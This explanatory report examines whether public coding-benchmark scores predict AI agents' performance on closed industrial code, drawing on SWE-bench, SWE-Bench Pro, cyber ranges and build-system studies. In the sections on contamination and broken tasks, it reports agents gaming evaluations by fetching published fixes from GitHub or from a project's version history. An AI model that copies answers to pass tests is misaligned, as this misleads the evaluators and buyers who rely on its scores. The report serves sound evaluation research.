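# Do public AI benchmark results hold for closed industrial code? Firmware, cryptographic code and private build systems

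## What does a public score measure, and what is different about a closed codebase?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for deciding which ones an AI model has solved. The model's score is the share of tasks it solved. AI developers publish scores on programming and security benchmarks with most new models, and companies use those scores to choose between models. Nearly all of the tasks come from open-source projects, whose code anyone can download, or from simulated computer networks that researchers set up for testing.

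Much industrial software sits in a closed codebase, source code that is not available outside the organisation that owns it. Lift control programs, the code that signs payments inside a bank and the ordering systems of large retailers are usually closed. A buyer who picks a model for such code by its public score is relying on transfer, the degree to which a result on one set of tasks predicts the result on another. How reliable that prediction is depends on what goes into the score.

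### From a bug report to a pass rate

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the format that most coding benchmarks follow, including SWE-Bench Pro. Its 2,294 tasks come from the history of 12 popular Python projects. One task, reprinted in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), concerns Django, a framework for building websites.

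The task starts with an issue, a bug report on the project's public page. In this one, a user reported that Django's login code queries the database even when nobody has supplied a username. The model gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix. In SWE-bench, the average issue is 195 words long, and the average codebase has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files.

A language model by itself only produces text. To work on a codebase, it needs a harness (sometimes called a "scaffold"), which is software that lets the model search files, run commands and edit code. The harness also returns the output of each command to the model, trims the conversation when it grows too long, and ends the run when the time or money runs out. The model and harness together make an agent. In the Django case, the agent has to find the login function among thousands of others and change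 it so that it stops early if the username is missing. Its answer is a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. Django's developers needed two new lines for this fix, while the average SWE-bench fix touches 33 lines.

The grader then decides whether the agent solved the task. Here it is a set of tests that the agent never sees, though a grader can also be a person, another model or a hidden string of text that the agent has to find. Some of the tests are fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the correct code change and pass after it. For the Django bug, such a test can attempt a login without a username, count the database queries and check that there were none. Others are regression tests, which pass both before and after the correct change and catch a patch that repairs the login but breaks something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. The pass rate, which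 is the number quoted in press releases, is the share of all tasks that the agent solved.

In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested had a pass rate of 1.96%. By October 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues) reported 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 on a repaired version of a benchmark designed to be harder.

How tasks are selected for a benchmark matters as much as how they are graded. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 code changes and kept those that resolved an issue, came with tests, and installed and ran without errors. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) began with 29.5 million changes and ended with 32,079 tasks, about one in 900. Requiring tests removed a large fraction of the changes at the outset, and even with an AI agent doing the installation, only around 20% of the repositories worked at the first attempt. A public score therefore measures performance on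 code that has tests and that an outsider can get running, and plenty of industrial code meets neither condition.

### The same steps in a cyber range

Security evaluators often use a cyber range instead, a simulated network for attack and defence exercises. *Cyber Ranges*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes replicas of an organisation's network, systems and applications, connected to a simulated internet. A range has a starting position, an objective and agreed evidence of success in place of issue text and a patch.

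Zero Energy, for example, is a cyber range from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it imitates a company that does sensitive research. The agent starts on one networked computer with no login credentials and must gain administrative control of the research systems. As evidence, it must produce a scrambled form of the administrator's password, which the grader can check automatically. The score is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. On longer ranges, evaluators also count intermediate steps, so an agent that stalls halfway still gets a score. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* does this on a 32-step range.

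An agent's starting access can change what a range score measures. In Zero Energy, a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as calling this starting point "assumed compromise". Success from there is evidence of what an agent can do inside a network, but much weaker evidence of whether it could get in.

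### What a newcomer to closed code lacks

Firmware is software stored in a device to control its hardware. For example, it may run a motor, read a temperature sensor or control whether a battery charges. An agent can test a website patch on any rented server within a minute, but testing a patch to a motor controller requires the controller or an emulator that imitates its chip closely enough, and an outsider often has neither. The chip's manual may also be confidential. Someone examining another company's device often has a binary-only target, meaning compiled software without its source code, so they can't search source files for the faulty function or patch a source line.

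Cryptographic code encrypts data, signs messages and generates keys. Much of it is open source, and it usually runs on an ordinary computer. The difficulty is instead that a newcomer lacks a full list of the properties that must hold. An ordinary test supplies an input and compares the output with the right answer. But an encryption routine can return the right answer for every test input and still leak information about the key by taking slightly longer with some keys than with others. It can also draw its keys from a source of random numbers that is too predictable. Tests that check only outputs will pass in both cases. Properties that a program must never violate are called invariants, and in a closed codebase the only record of one may be the memory of the engineer who relied on it.

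A build system is the set of tools that turn source code into a running program and run its tests. Open-source projects in Python, Go or JavaScript mostly share a few such tools, and the manuals and forum answers about them are public, so models have had ample chance to train on them. A company's own build system has commands, configuration files and library names that appear nowhere in public. The usual command produces an error, and until somebody explains the right one, an agent can't run the tests and has to submit its patch without testing it.

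A payment terminal can have all of these problems at once. Large organisations also face more ordinary obstacles. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) lists sparse tests, partial requirements, private dependencies, and changes that begin in one repository but depend on an interface in a second and a data format in a third. Jarmak argues that finding the relevant code then becomes harder than editing it. The argument rests mostly on reasoning about workloads, with few measurements of agents, but it fits the way benchmark makers select their tasks.

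### The transfer gap and what can produce it

For a model *m*, the transfer gap is its score on public tasks minus its score on closed tasks:

$$\text{gap}(m) = \text{score}(m, \text{public}) - \text{score}(m, \text{closed})$$

Both scores have to come from the same harness settings, budget and number of attempts. A model that solves 80% of the public tasks and 55% of the closed ones has a gap of 25 points. That gap may not be due entirely to the code being closed, because at least five different things can produce it.

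Contamination, the exposure of a model in training to benchmark tasks or their solutions, raises the public score but not the score on closed code. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the Django task's number and a fragment of the issue, the model wrote out the fix, including the exact condition in the new lines. Every frontier model in that audit could reproduce the fix or details of the text for at least some tasks. Agents with internet access can also fetch a published solution during the run, which also raises the score. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. A closed codebase normally has no published solution that a model could have seen in training or could fetch during the run.

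Closed tasks may be harder than public ones, with longer changes and vaguer instructions. Scores would drop just as much on equally hard public tasks, so this part of the gap between public and closed scores would not be due to the code being secret.

Unfamiliar code is easy to confuse with contamination because both can widen the gap between a model's score on a public benchmark and its performance on private code. Even if a particular Django task was not in its training data, a model has been trained on a lot of Django code and code that uses Django, so it can probably locate the login function. It doesn't have that advantage in a private codebase.

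The environment or harness may also work less well for the closed tasks, for example because a dependency is missing or the test command fails. Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters in general. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in one harness and 55.4% in another. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, are more sceptical. They ran seven models in three harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. Switching harnesses changed about as many task outcomes as a plain rerun did. Where they had enough data to limit the possible difference between two harnesses, the upper limit was 2 to 5 points. For scale, they cite ten identical runs on one benchmark whose scores spread by up to 6 points. They did find exceptions for particular pairings of model and harness, with one harness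 trailing by 8 to 9 points with one model and leading by 14 with another.

The harness seems to matter most when context is scarce. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to a window of 20,480 tokens, which is very little for this kind of work. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with one harness configuration and 72 with another that shortened old tool output and reacted when the agent got stuck. Context is probably also scarce in a private codebase of tens of millions of lines, even with a much larger window. Developers also tune their harnesses on public benchmarks, keeping the changes that raise the score, and Jarmak points out that this can inflate a public result without any change to the model.

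Finally, graders may differ in strictness even when the protocol is identical. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken, some because the tests rejected correct patches and others because they accepted incomplete ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* highlights one task whose description called for a single space but whose hidden test required two. Excessive leniency can be just as bad. When Jarmak ran a dummy agent that only repeated its instructions, some graders in a benchmark of enterprise-scale tasks gave it credit. For closed code, a company with few tests may accept half-finished patches, while a company that has a senior engineer review every patch may reject work that passes all the tests.

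The gap between the public and closed scores is a single number, so it doesn't show how much each of these causes contributes. Some raise the public score and others lower the closed one. Even a matched control, a set of unreleased tasks chosen to match the public ones in kind and difficulty, leaves several causes mixed together. Jarmak notes that the difference between public and control scores combines training exposure, familiarity and tuning to the benchmark.

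### Two models with the same public score

Suppose a company that makes lift controllers tests two models on 100 public tasks and 100 tasks from its own codebase. Models A and B each solve 80 of the public tasks. On the company's tasks, A solves 70 and B solves 45, so the gap between public and private scores is 10 points for A and 35 for B.

Contamination could explain B's lower score on the lift code. In that case, B's training data included 35 of the public tasks with their solutions, and B would otherwise have failed all of them. Its real success rate on new work was always 45%, and the switch to lift code did not reduce it. Another possible explanation involves no contamination. B relies on running the tests and correcting its mistakes, but the harness cannot start the company's build system, so B submits 35 patches with mistakes that a test run would have exposed. A makes fewer such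 mistakes to begin with. If engineers repair the build command, B's score rises to 80% under the second explanation and stays at 45% under the first. Both explanations fit the original two scores, so the company cannot tell from those scores whether the repair is worth paying for.

A's 10-point gap could be due to chance. With 100 independent tasks on each side, the difference between 80% and 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. B's 35-point gap is much larger than the margin of error.

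Models with equal public scores can still perform differently on harder tasks, even when no closed code is involved. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are tied on 591 of the tasks in Dan and colleagues' repaired benchmark, but on the other 51, which are harder, Astra solves 46 and Gemini 30. The selection of those 51 probably exaggerates the gap, since a task qualified only if at least two of five model families had failed it. The gap would still matter to a company whose work resembled those tasks.

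### Gaps near zero and below

A gap near zero can mean that the model does equally well on both kinds of code. It can also mean that two errors cancel, for example when contamination adds 12 points to the public score and easier tasks at the company add 12 points to the closed one. Very weak models automatically have small gaps. The best model of 2023 had a public score of 1.96%, so its gap could not have exceeded two points even if it had failed every closed task.

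Negative gaps, where the model scores higher on the closed code, can have ordinary causes. A company's backlog may consist mostly of small, well-described repairs, or its tests may accept poor patches. The public tests may also reject correct patches. If a model writes correct patches for 90% of both public and closed tasks, but a fifth of the public tasks, spread evenly, have tests that reject any correct patch, its public score is 72%. If the company's tests are sound, its closed score is 90% and the gap is −18 percentage points.

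Flaws like these lower real scores. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. One task required the program to drop ".app" from an application's name, but the instructions didn't mention this, and no agent configuration had solved it. Once the instructions stated the rule, all five systems solved it. Repairs of this kind, along with better models, have pushed the top public scores so close to 100% that the leading systems can no longer have a large negative gap. With a public score of 99.4%, the lowest possible gap is −0.6 points. For a model with that score, the gap nearly equals its failure rate on the closed tasks, which only a test on closed tasks can measure.

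## Do coding agents score lower on private repositories?

Coding agents scored lower on private repositories in the main published comparison. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and runs benchmarks, gave agents the same kind of task on open-source projects and on code it had bought from start-ups. Every model with a score on both did worse on the start-up code. For the four models whose two scores are easiest to compare, the gap is between 5 and 16 points. The cause of the gap is much less clear. The strongest models of late 2026 have no score on the start-up code.

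Contamination is the most obvious possible explanation for lower scores on private repositories. There is good evidence that models have seen public benchmark tasks in training, but it is harder to estimate how many points this adds to their public scores.

### What models remembered from SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. OpenAI made it in 2024 by having three software engineers check each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. It became the standard coding benchmark in model announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and stopped reporting scores on it.

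The auditors picked 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team rechecked every problem they raised. The auditors judged 59.4% of the tasks to be flawed. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct patch failed if it called the function something else. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one change to the algebra library SymPy had fixed three bugs, and the tests checked all three although the description covered only one.

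The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were chosen because a strong model struggled with them, and broken tests are likely to be concentrated there. Even if every other task was sound, the approximately 82 flawed tasks mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed, more than the 5 to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had once estimated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

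For the other half of the audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5 had access to the correct fix, so another model checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change to the astronomy library Astropy, and the comment above it, word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix, including the exact line numbers, from only the task's number.

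Memorization can help a model pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One Django task has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly specified in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. A model that hadn't been trained on Django's release notes would have had to guess. Every model is in that position on closed code, so an unfair test there lowers all of their scores, while on public code it lowers only the scores of models that haven't memorized the answer.

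This evidence doesn't show how many points memorisation adds to a model's score, because a model that can recite a fix might have solved the task without having seen it. To estimate this, Prathifkumar and colleagues compared Claude models' performance on SWE-bench Verified and on tasks from other popular Python projects. The models did much better on SWE-bench Verified, as they would if they had memorised parts of it. But the researchers didn't match the tasks for difficulty. If the other projects had vaguer bug reports or relevant files that were harder to find, the models would have done worse on those tasks even without memorisation.

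### The three parts of SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, tried to deal with contamination through the choice of code. Their benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three sets that differ in who can see what:

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Code | Tasks and tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | open source | published |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | open source | unpublished |
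| Commercial | 276 | 18 | closed, from start-ups | unpublished |

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release the source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues reasoned that AI companies would keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons. The licences are a deterrent at best, since anyone can still download the code, but they seem to have helped somewhat. When OpenAI ran its memory test on SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, it found fewer and milder cases of memorisation, and no model could write out a complete fix word for word. The published tasks have had more time to enter the training data of models trained since then.

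The commercial set has a much stronger barrier. Scale bought the repositories from early-stage start-ups and releases only the scores.

Scale built the tasks in all three sets in roughly the same way. It took pairs of consecutive versions of a codebase in which the later version fixed a bug or added a feature. Engineers set up an environment to run the tests and discarded tests that were irrelevant or gave inconsistent results. They also rewrote each task's description and added a list of requirements, plus the names of any new functions that the tests use. Scale excluded trivial changes, and the average solution changes 107 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in the original SWE-bench.

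The held-out set could help explain a gap between the public and commercial sets. It uses public code but unpublished tasks, so a drop from the public set to the held-out set would suggest that agents had been exposed to the published tasks or that developers had tuned their agents on them. A further drop from the held-out set to the commercial set would suggest that the closed code itself, or harder tasks, lowered the scores. Even this would not separate the causes perfectly, because the fixes behind the held-out tasks are in those projects' public history. Scale is keeping the held-out set for a future check on overfitting and has not released scores on it, so only the public and commercial scores can be compared.

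### The first results, from 2025

The *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard page from Scale Labs, Scale's research arm, summarises the first comparison with two models. GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public set and 14.9% on the commercial one, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. These are old models with low scores by the standards of late 2026, but the results are useful because Deng and colleagues published enough detail to compare six pairs of scores. All the runs below used the SWE-agent harness with a limit of 50 turns per task, where a turn is one action by the model, such as opening a file or running a test.

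| Model | Public (%) | Commercial (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 25.9 | 15.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 23.3 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 |

Scale Labs evidently quotes the medium-effort GPT-5 result, although the public score differs by 0.2 points between the two sources. The public runs had a spending cap of $2 per task. Deng and colleagues don't state the cap for the commercial runs, so the two sets of runs may not match exactly.

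It is easy to exaggerate the gap on this benchmark by accidentally comparing runs with different limits. Scale later reran several models on the public set with 250 turns and no spending cap, and Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 17.6% to 42.7%. Its commercial score remained 9.1%. Morph, a company that sells coding models and tools, lists the new public score beside the commercial one in its overview of the benchmark, which makes it look as though Sonnet 4 scores 34 points lower on private code. Under similar limits, the difference is 8.5 points. The other 25 points come from the looser limits on the public run. The same table shows a 27-point gap for GPT-5, compared with 8 to 10 points under similar limits.

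The size of the budget effect also suggests one reason agents might have scored lower on closed code in 2025. GPT-5 at high effort never submitted a patch for 73% of the public tasks it failed. An agent that needs more of its 50 turns to find its way around an unfamiliar codebase will run out more often, even if it could have written the fix. Deng and colleagues broke down failures only for the public set, to avoid leaking information about the commercial code, so their results can't confirm this. If this explanation is right, part of the 2025 gap came from tight limits and should shrink for anyone willing to pay for longer runs.

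### How certain are these gaps?

A pass rate from 276 tasks is imprecise. If the tasks are independent of each other, the standard error of the gap between two pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, from *n*₁ and *n*₂ tasks, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the 731 public tasks and 14.9% of the 276 commercial tasks, a gap of 8.2 points with a standard error of 2.65 points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, runs from about 3 to 13 points. For Claude Opus 4.1, the same calculation gives −0.5 to 10 points. GPT-5's gap is therefore hard to attribute to chance, while Opus 4.1's could just about be zero. Most of the uncertainty comes from the commercial set because it is much smaller.

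But tasks from the same repository aren't independent, because an agent that does well on some of them tends to do well on others. Deng and colleagues found some public repositories where every model scored below 10%, and others where certain models scored above 50%. Results from the same repository partly repeat the same information, so 731 tasks from 11 repositories provide less information than 731 tasks from 731 repositories would.

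A standard correction multiplies the variance of each score by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where *m* is the average number of tasks per repository and ρ measures how alike the results within a repository are. The public set has about 66 tasks per repository and the commercial set about 15. Scale hasn't published ρ, so take 0.05 as an illustration. For a model with GPT-5's public score, that corresponds to pass rates that typically vary by about 9 points from one repository to the next, which seems modest given the range that Deng and colleagues report. The variance of the public score then goes up by a factor of 4.3 and that of the commercial score by 1.7. GPT-5's interval widens to about 0 to 17 points, and Opus 4.1's to −4 to 14.

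The narrow interval is enough for someone who only wants to know how GPT-5 does on these 29 repositories. Estimating how it would do on a company's own code requires the wide interval, because that code is outside the sample. Adding more repositories would do the most to narrow the wide interval, while another thousand tasks from the same 11 public projects would hardly change it.

All six models in the table scored lower on the private repositories, but they attempted the same tasks, so their results are not independent evidence. If Scale happened to buy from start-ups with unusually difficult code, all six scores would have been lower.

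### The 2026 leaderboards

Scale has since tested newer models on both sets. The public scores below come from Scale Labs, and the commercial scores come from Morph's September 2026 copy of Scale's private leaderboard. Morph is a vendor, so its copy is not an ideal source, but its public scores match Scale's and its older commercial scores match those of Deng and colleagues. The intervals assume that tasks are independent, so they are too narrow for generalising to other codebases.

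| Model | Public (%) | Commercial (%) | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 10.0 | 3 to 17 |
| GPT-5.4 (xHigh) | 59.1 | 43.4 | 15.7 | 9 to 23 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0 | 44.7 | 10.3 | 3 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 | 47.1 | 4.8 | −2 to 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1 | 32.2 | 13.9 | 7 to 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9 | 23.4 | 22.5 | 16 to 29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.3 | 18.0 | 25.3 | 20 to 31 |
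| GPT-5.2 Codex | 41.0 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 7 to 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 | 6.1 | 0 to 12 |

The first four rows are the most trustworthy because Scale marks both scores as coming from runs with the same harness, mini-swe-agent. Among these, Claude Opus 4.6's score drops the least and GPT-5.4's the most.

The gaps of more than 20 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro may be unreliable, because Scale's public board mixes runs limited to 50 turns with runs limited to 250, and Morph's copy of the private board doesn't record the limits. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the public score rose by 6 points and the commercial score by 24. The newer model may be that much better with unfamiliar code, or the difference may come from the harness, which Scale changed between the two. Sonnet 4's scores show that changing the protocol can have a large effect.

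The model with the top public score loses about as many points on private code as the top model did in 2025, but a much smaller share of its score. GPT-5 at high effort lost 10 of its 26 points (39%), while Muse Spark 1.1 lost 10 of its 61.5 (16%). The four mini-swe-agent models lost between 9% and 27% of their public scores. The limits also changed between the two years, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

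The order of the models also changes. GPT-5.4 ranks second on the public set and fourth on the commercial one, while Claude Opus 4.6 does the reverse. GPT-5.4's 7-point lead over Opus 4.6 on public tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 4-point deficit on commercial tasks could be, since the margin of error for a difference between two models on 276 tasks is about 8 points. The results therefore better support the conclusion that GPT-5.4's public lead did not carry over than the conclusion that Opus 4.6 is better on closed code. The difference between the two models' scores shifted by 11 points from public to commercial tasks, with a margin of error of about 10.

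Rankings can also change between two open codebases. In ISO-Bench, agents try to speed up two open-source systems for running language models, and the agents ranked differently on each. A buyer can therefore expect some change in ranking with any new codebase, and can't attribute all of it to the code being private.

Using model developers' own scores makes the comparison worse, because developers run SWE-Bench Pro in harnesses they have tuned themselves. According to Morph, GPT-5.2 Codex scores 56.4% in OpenAI's harness, which is 29 points above Scale's commercial score of 27.7%. Scale's public score is 13 points above its commercial score.

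### What broken tasks do to the gap

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It had checked the benchmark's tasks after the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Researchers working with AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and confirmed 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Software engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same tasks and confirmed 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's published estimate is about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole public set, judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, some of them because the tests required class names that nobody could have inferred.

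A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high given those figures. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, as the engineers found, the sound ones can contribute at most 65.9 points, so the leading model earned at least 14 points on broken tasks. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little, but the engineers gave that as the main fault for only 9.4% of the benchmark. At least 5 points therefore came from tasks whose tests required something that the description omitted or got wrong. The count from the AI-assisted review gives a similar minimum of about 4. A model can earn these points by inferring the project's conventions from nearby code, a legitimate skill that should also work on closed code. It can also remember or copy the original fix, which would raise only the public score.

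Even without any memorisation, faulty grading distorts the gap. Suppose that a model writes correct patches for a share *q* of the tasks, that the tests reject a fraction *r* of correct patches, and that they accept a fraction *a* of incorrect ones. Its measured score is

$$\text{score} = a + (1 - a - r)\,q$$

If both sets have the same grading faults, the transfer gap looks smaller than it is, because the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − *a* − *r*). With *r* at 20% and *a* at 5%, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 15.

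OpenAI's audit covered only the public tasks, so it is unknown whether the commercial tasks share these faults. They were extracted and rewritten in the same way, so they probably have similar faults, but the proportion could differ. If the commercial tasks have stricter tests, part of the apparent loss on private code is a grading problem. If their tests are more lenient, the real loss is larger than it appears in the table.

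Copying is a separate problem that may also affect the private set. The test environments for the public tasks included each project's full version history, which contained the later fix. Morph cites a March 2026 bug report in which a user found that Claude Opus 4.6, running in mini-swe-agent, had looked up the answer this way in 21 of 100 tasks. The maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale hasn't said which version of the harness produced which score. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the benchmark after finding models that copied from project histories.

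Opus 4.6 also has the smallest gap of the four models that ran in mini-swe-agent. If it could copy answers only on the public tasks, its public score is too high and its true gap is even smaller, possibly zero. But if the commercial environments also contained their histories, the model could have copied answers there too, even though the code isn't on the internet, and its 47.1% would overstate how well it can solve a company's unsolved problems.

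### The repaired benchmark has no private half

Scale released SWE-Bench Pro V2, a repaired version of the public set with 642 tasks, on 22 September 2026. Agents now work offline, so they can no longer fetch a fix from the internet, and grading takes place in a clean environment. The top three models on the Scale Labs leaderboards solve nearly all the tasks: Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, Gemini 4 Argon scores 99.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 99.1%. Of the 51 harder tasks, Opus 5 solves 50 and the other two solve 47 each.

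Scale lists two SWE-Bench Pro V2 boards, full and hard. Both use open-source tasks, and there is no private V2 board. The private board that Morph copied lists 14 models, but not Opus 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. SWE-Bench Pro therefore can't be used to measure the gap between public and private scores for the models a company would consider buying in December 2026.

Running the new models on the old commercial set would not give a fair comparison with their public scores. Suppose a model writes correct patches for 95% of tasks in both sets, and the commercial tests have the fault rates from the example above. The model would score around 95% on the repaired public set and 76% on the unrepaired commercial one, a gap of 19 points caused entirely by faulty tests. Scale would first have to repair the commercial tasks to the same standard as the public ones.

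Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a much smaller benchmark of ten tasks from private production codebases that the company licensed from other businesses. The tasks include correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system, often across several services. Of eight combinations of model and harness, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored highest, at 38.8%. With the same harness, Fable 5.1 scores 99.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

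The 60-point difference is surprisingly large, but it is based on only ten tasks. Specific Labs scored 640 runs, or eight attempts per task for each combination, but repeated attempts at one task are weak evidence of how the model would do on others. If Fable 5.1 solved some of the tasks nearly every time and the rest almost never, the margin of error would be around plus or minus 30 points. That is too small to explain the difference from the public score.

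Harder tasks could explain the lower score, however. Specific Labs chose tasks with business consequences and company-specific rules, whereas most SWE-Bench Pro tasks are self-contained changes with a list of requirements. Without a matched control, it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the code being private. The result does show that a model can be nearly perfect on the leading public benchmark and still fail most attempts at a set of real commercial tasks.

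### Can start-up code stand in for industrial code?

The code in the commercial set comes from early-stage start-ups, although Deng and colleagues call its problems "enterprise-grade" and attribute the low scores to the difficulty of navigating enterprise codebases. A start-up's product is usually a few years old and built from popular open-source frameworks that every model handles well. A bank's payment system or a lift controller may contain decades of code, and few of the people who wrote it will still be there to explain it.

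Scale's preparation also removed most of the obstacles that a newcomer to closed code would face. Professional engineers got each codebase running, with all its dependencies, before any agent saw it, so agents on the commercial set never have to work out an unfamiliar build system. They also never work on code without tests, because Scale needed tests to grade the patches. Both choices are reasonable for a benchmark, but they mean that the commercial scores measure how agents perform when the source code is unfamiliar and nearly everything else works.

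When Deng and colleagues removed the written requirements and left only the problem description, GPT-5 dropped from 25.9% to 8.4% on the public set, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 8.2%. Both models lost more than they did when moving from public to commercial code. Part of the drop comes from grading, because the tests require particular names and behaviour and reject good patches that do things differently. Engineers reviewing patches by hand would not reject those. But few companies list requirements for each bug, and an agent that has to ask or guess will sometimes build the wrong thing.

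This suggests that the gaps on the commercial set understate those for older, stranger or less well-prepared code. For some companies, though, they may be overstated. Start-ups often write little documentation and change their designs in a hurry, so an agent might find it easier to work at a large firm with careful engineering standards and a well-maintained test suite.

The choice of repositories could also produce a gap unrelated to privacy. Agents in the 2025 runs generally did better in Go and Python than in JavaScript and TypeScript. If the start-ups wrote more of their code in JavaScript and TypeScript, as makers of web products often do, agents would score lower on it even if it were all public. Deng and colleagues chart patch size, task type and language only for the public set, so outsiders cannot adjust for such differences.

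For a manufacturer, the programming languages are a more basic limitation. Nearly all the tasks are in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript or Go, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that Java, C++ and Rust are underrepresented. Engineers write most firmware in C and C++. A lift company that looks up a model's commercial score will learn how the model performs on web applications written in other languages and tested on an ordinary server.

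## What changes behind a private build system?

Scale's engineers set up every start-up codebase in advance, so the most detailed evidence on how agents cope with unfamiliar build tools comes from Meta. Its developers use AI assistants in a monorepo, one very large repository that holds most of a company's code. Meta's build tools affect how well an agent can check its own work, and limit which tasks a benchmark can include and how long those tasks stay usable.

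### What an agent needs from a build system

Before an agent can test a change, it needs compatible versions of the project's dependencies (the outside libraries the code uses). It also needs the right compiler, which translates source code into a program, and the right settings for it. The choice of compiler can affect safety, since some compilers undo protections in cryptographic code while making it faster.

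For an open-source Java project, all of this often takes one command. Many such projects use Maven, a build tool that reads the file `pom.xml`, downloads the libraries listed there, compiles the code and runs the tests. If a library is missing, the error message usually includes its name, and the agent can look for it in a public archive. Models have learned a lot about such files from public code, and about those used by Make, which is common in C projects, and Bazel, which Google developed from its internal build tool.

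Suppose the lift company builds its controllers with a tool that its own engineers wrote 15 years ago. An agent can read the configuration files and guess at the syntax, but it can't guess that the tests run only after someone reserves a test device, or that "error 417" means the compiler's licence has expired. If it can search an internal wiki that explains this, it may get the build working in a few minutes. Otherwise it has to ask someone. Switching to a public tool such as Bazel would only partly help, because companies add their own rules and commands to it, and a model won't know those unless the company has trained it on internal code.

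Large codebases also make it harder to choose tests. In a small project, an agent can run every test after each edit. Jarmak points out that in large organisations the full set is often too slow to run on every change, so the build system has to select the few tests a change is likely to affect. An agent that doesn't know how to ask for those tests may run the wrong ones, see them pass and conclude that its patch works.

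### How well do agents build public projects?

For *Build-Bench*, Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) asked agents to compile open-source C and C++ projects. They drew 385 projects at random from GitHub, excluding the least popular ones, and kept the 148 that human experts managed to build. Most used Make or CMake, a similar public tool. An agent started on a nearly empty Linux system and succeeded if it produced every program file on an expert's list.

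The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate of 66.4%, although the detailed results give 67.6%. Success varied a lot between identical runs. With GPT-4o, the same agent built 45.6% of the projects in its worst run and 58.8% in its best.

An older agent, CompileAgent, built 89% of a set of 100 popular projects but only about half of the projects in Build-Bench. Popular projects tend to have better instructions, and models are more likely to have memorised how to build them. Either could explain the drop. Models are unlikely to have memorised how to build a company's internal code.

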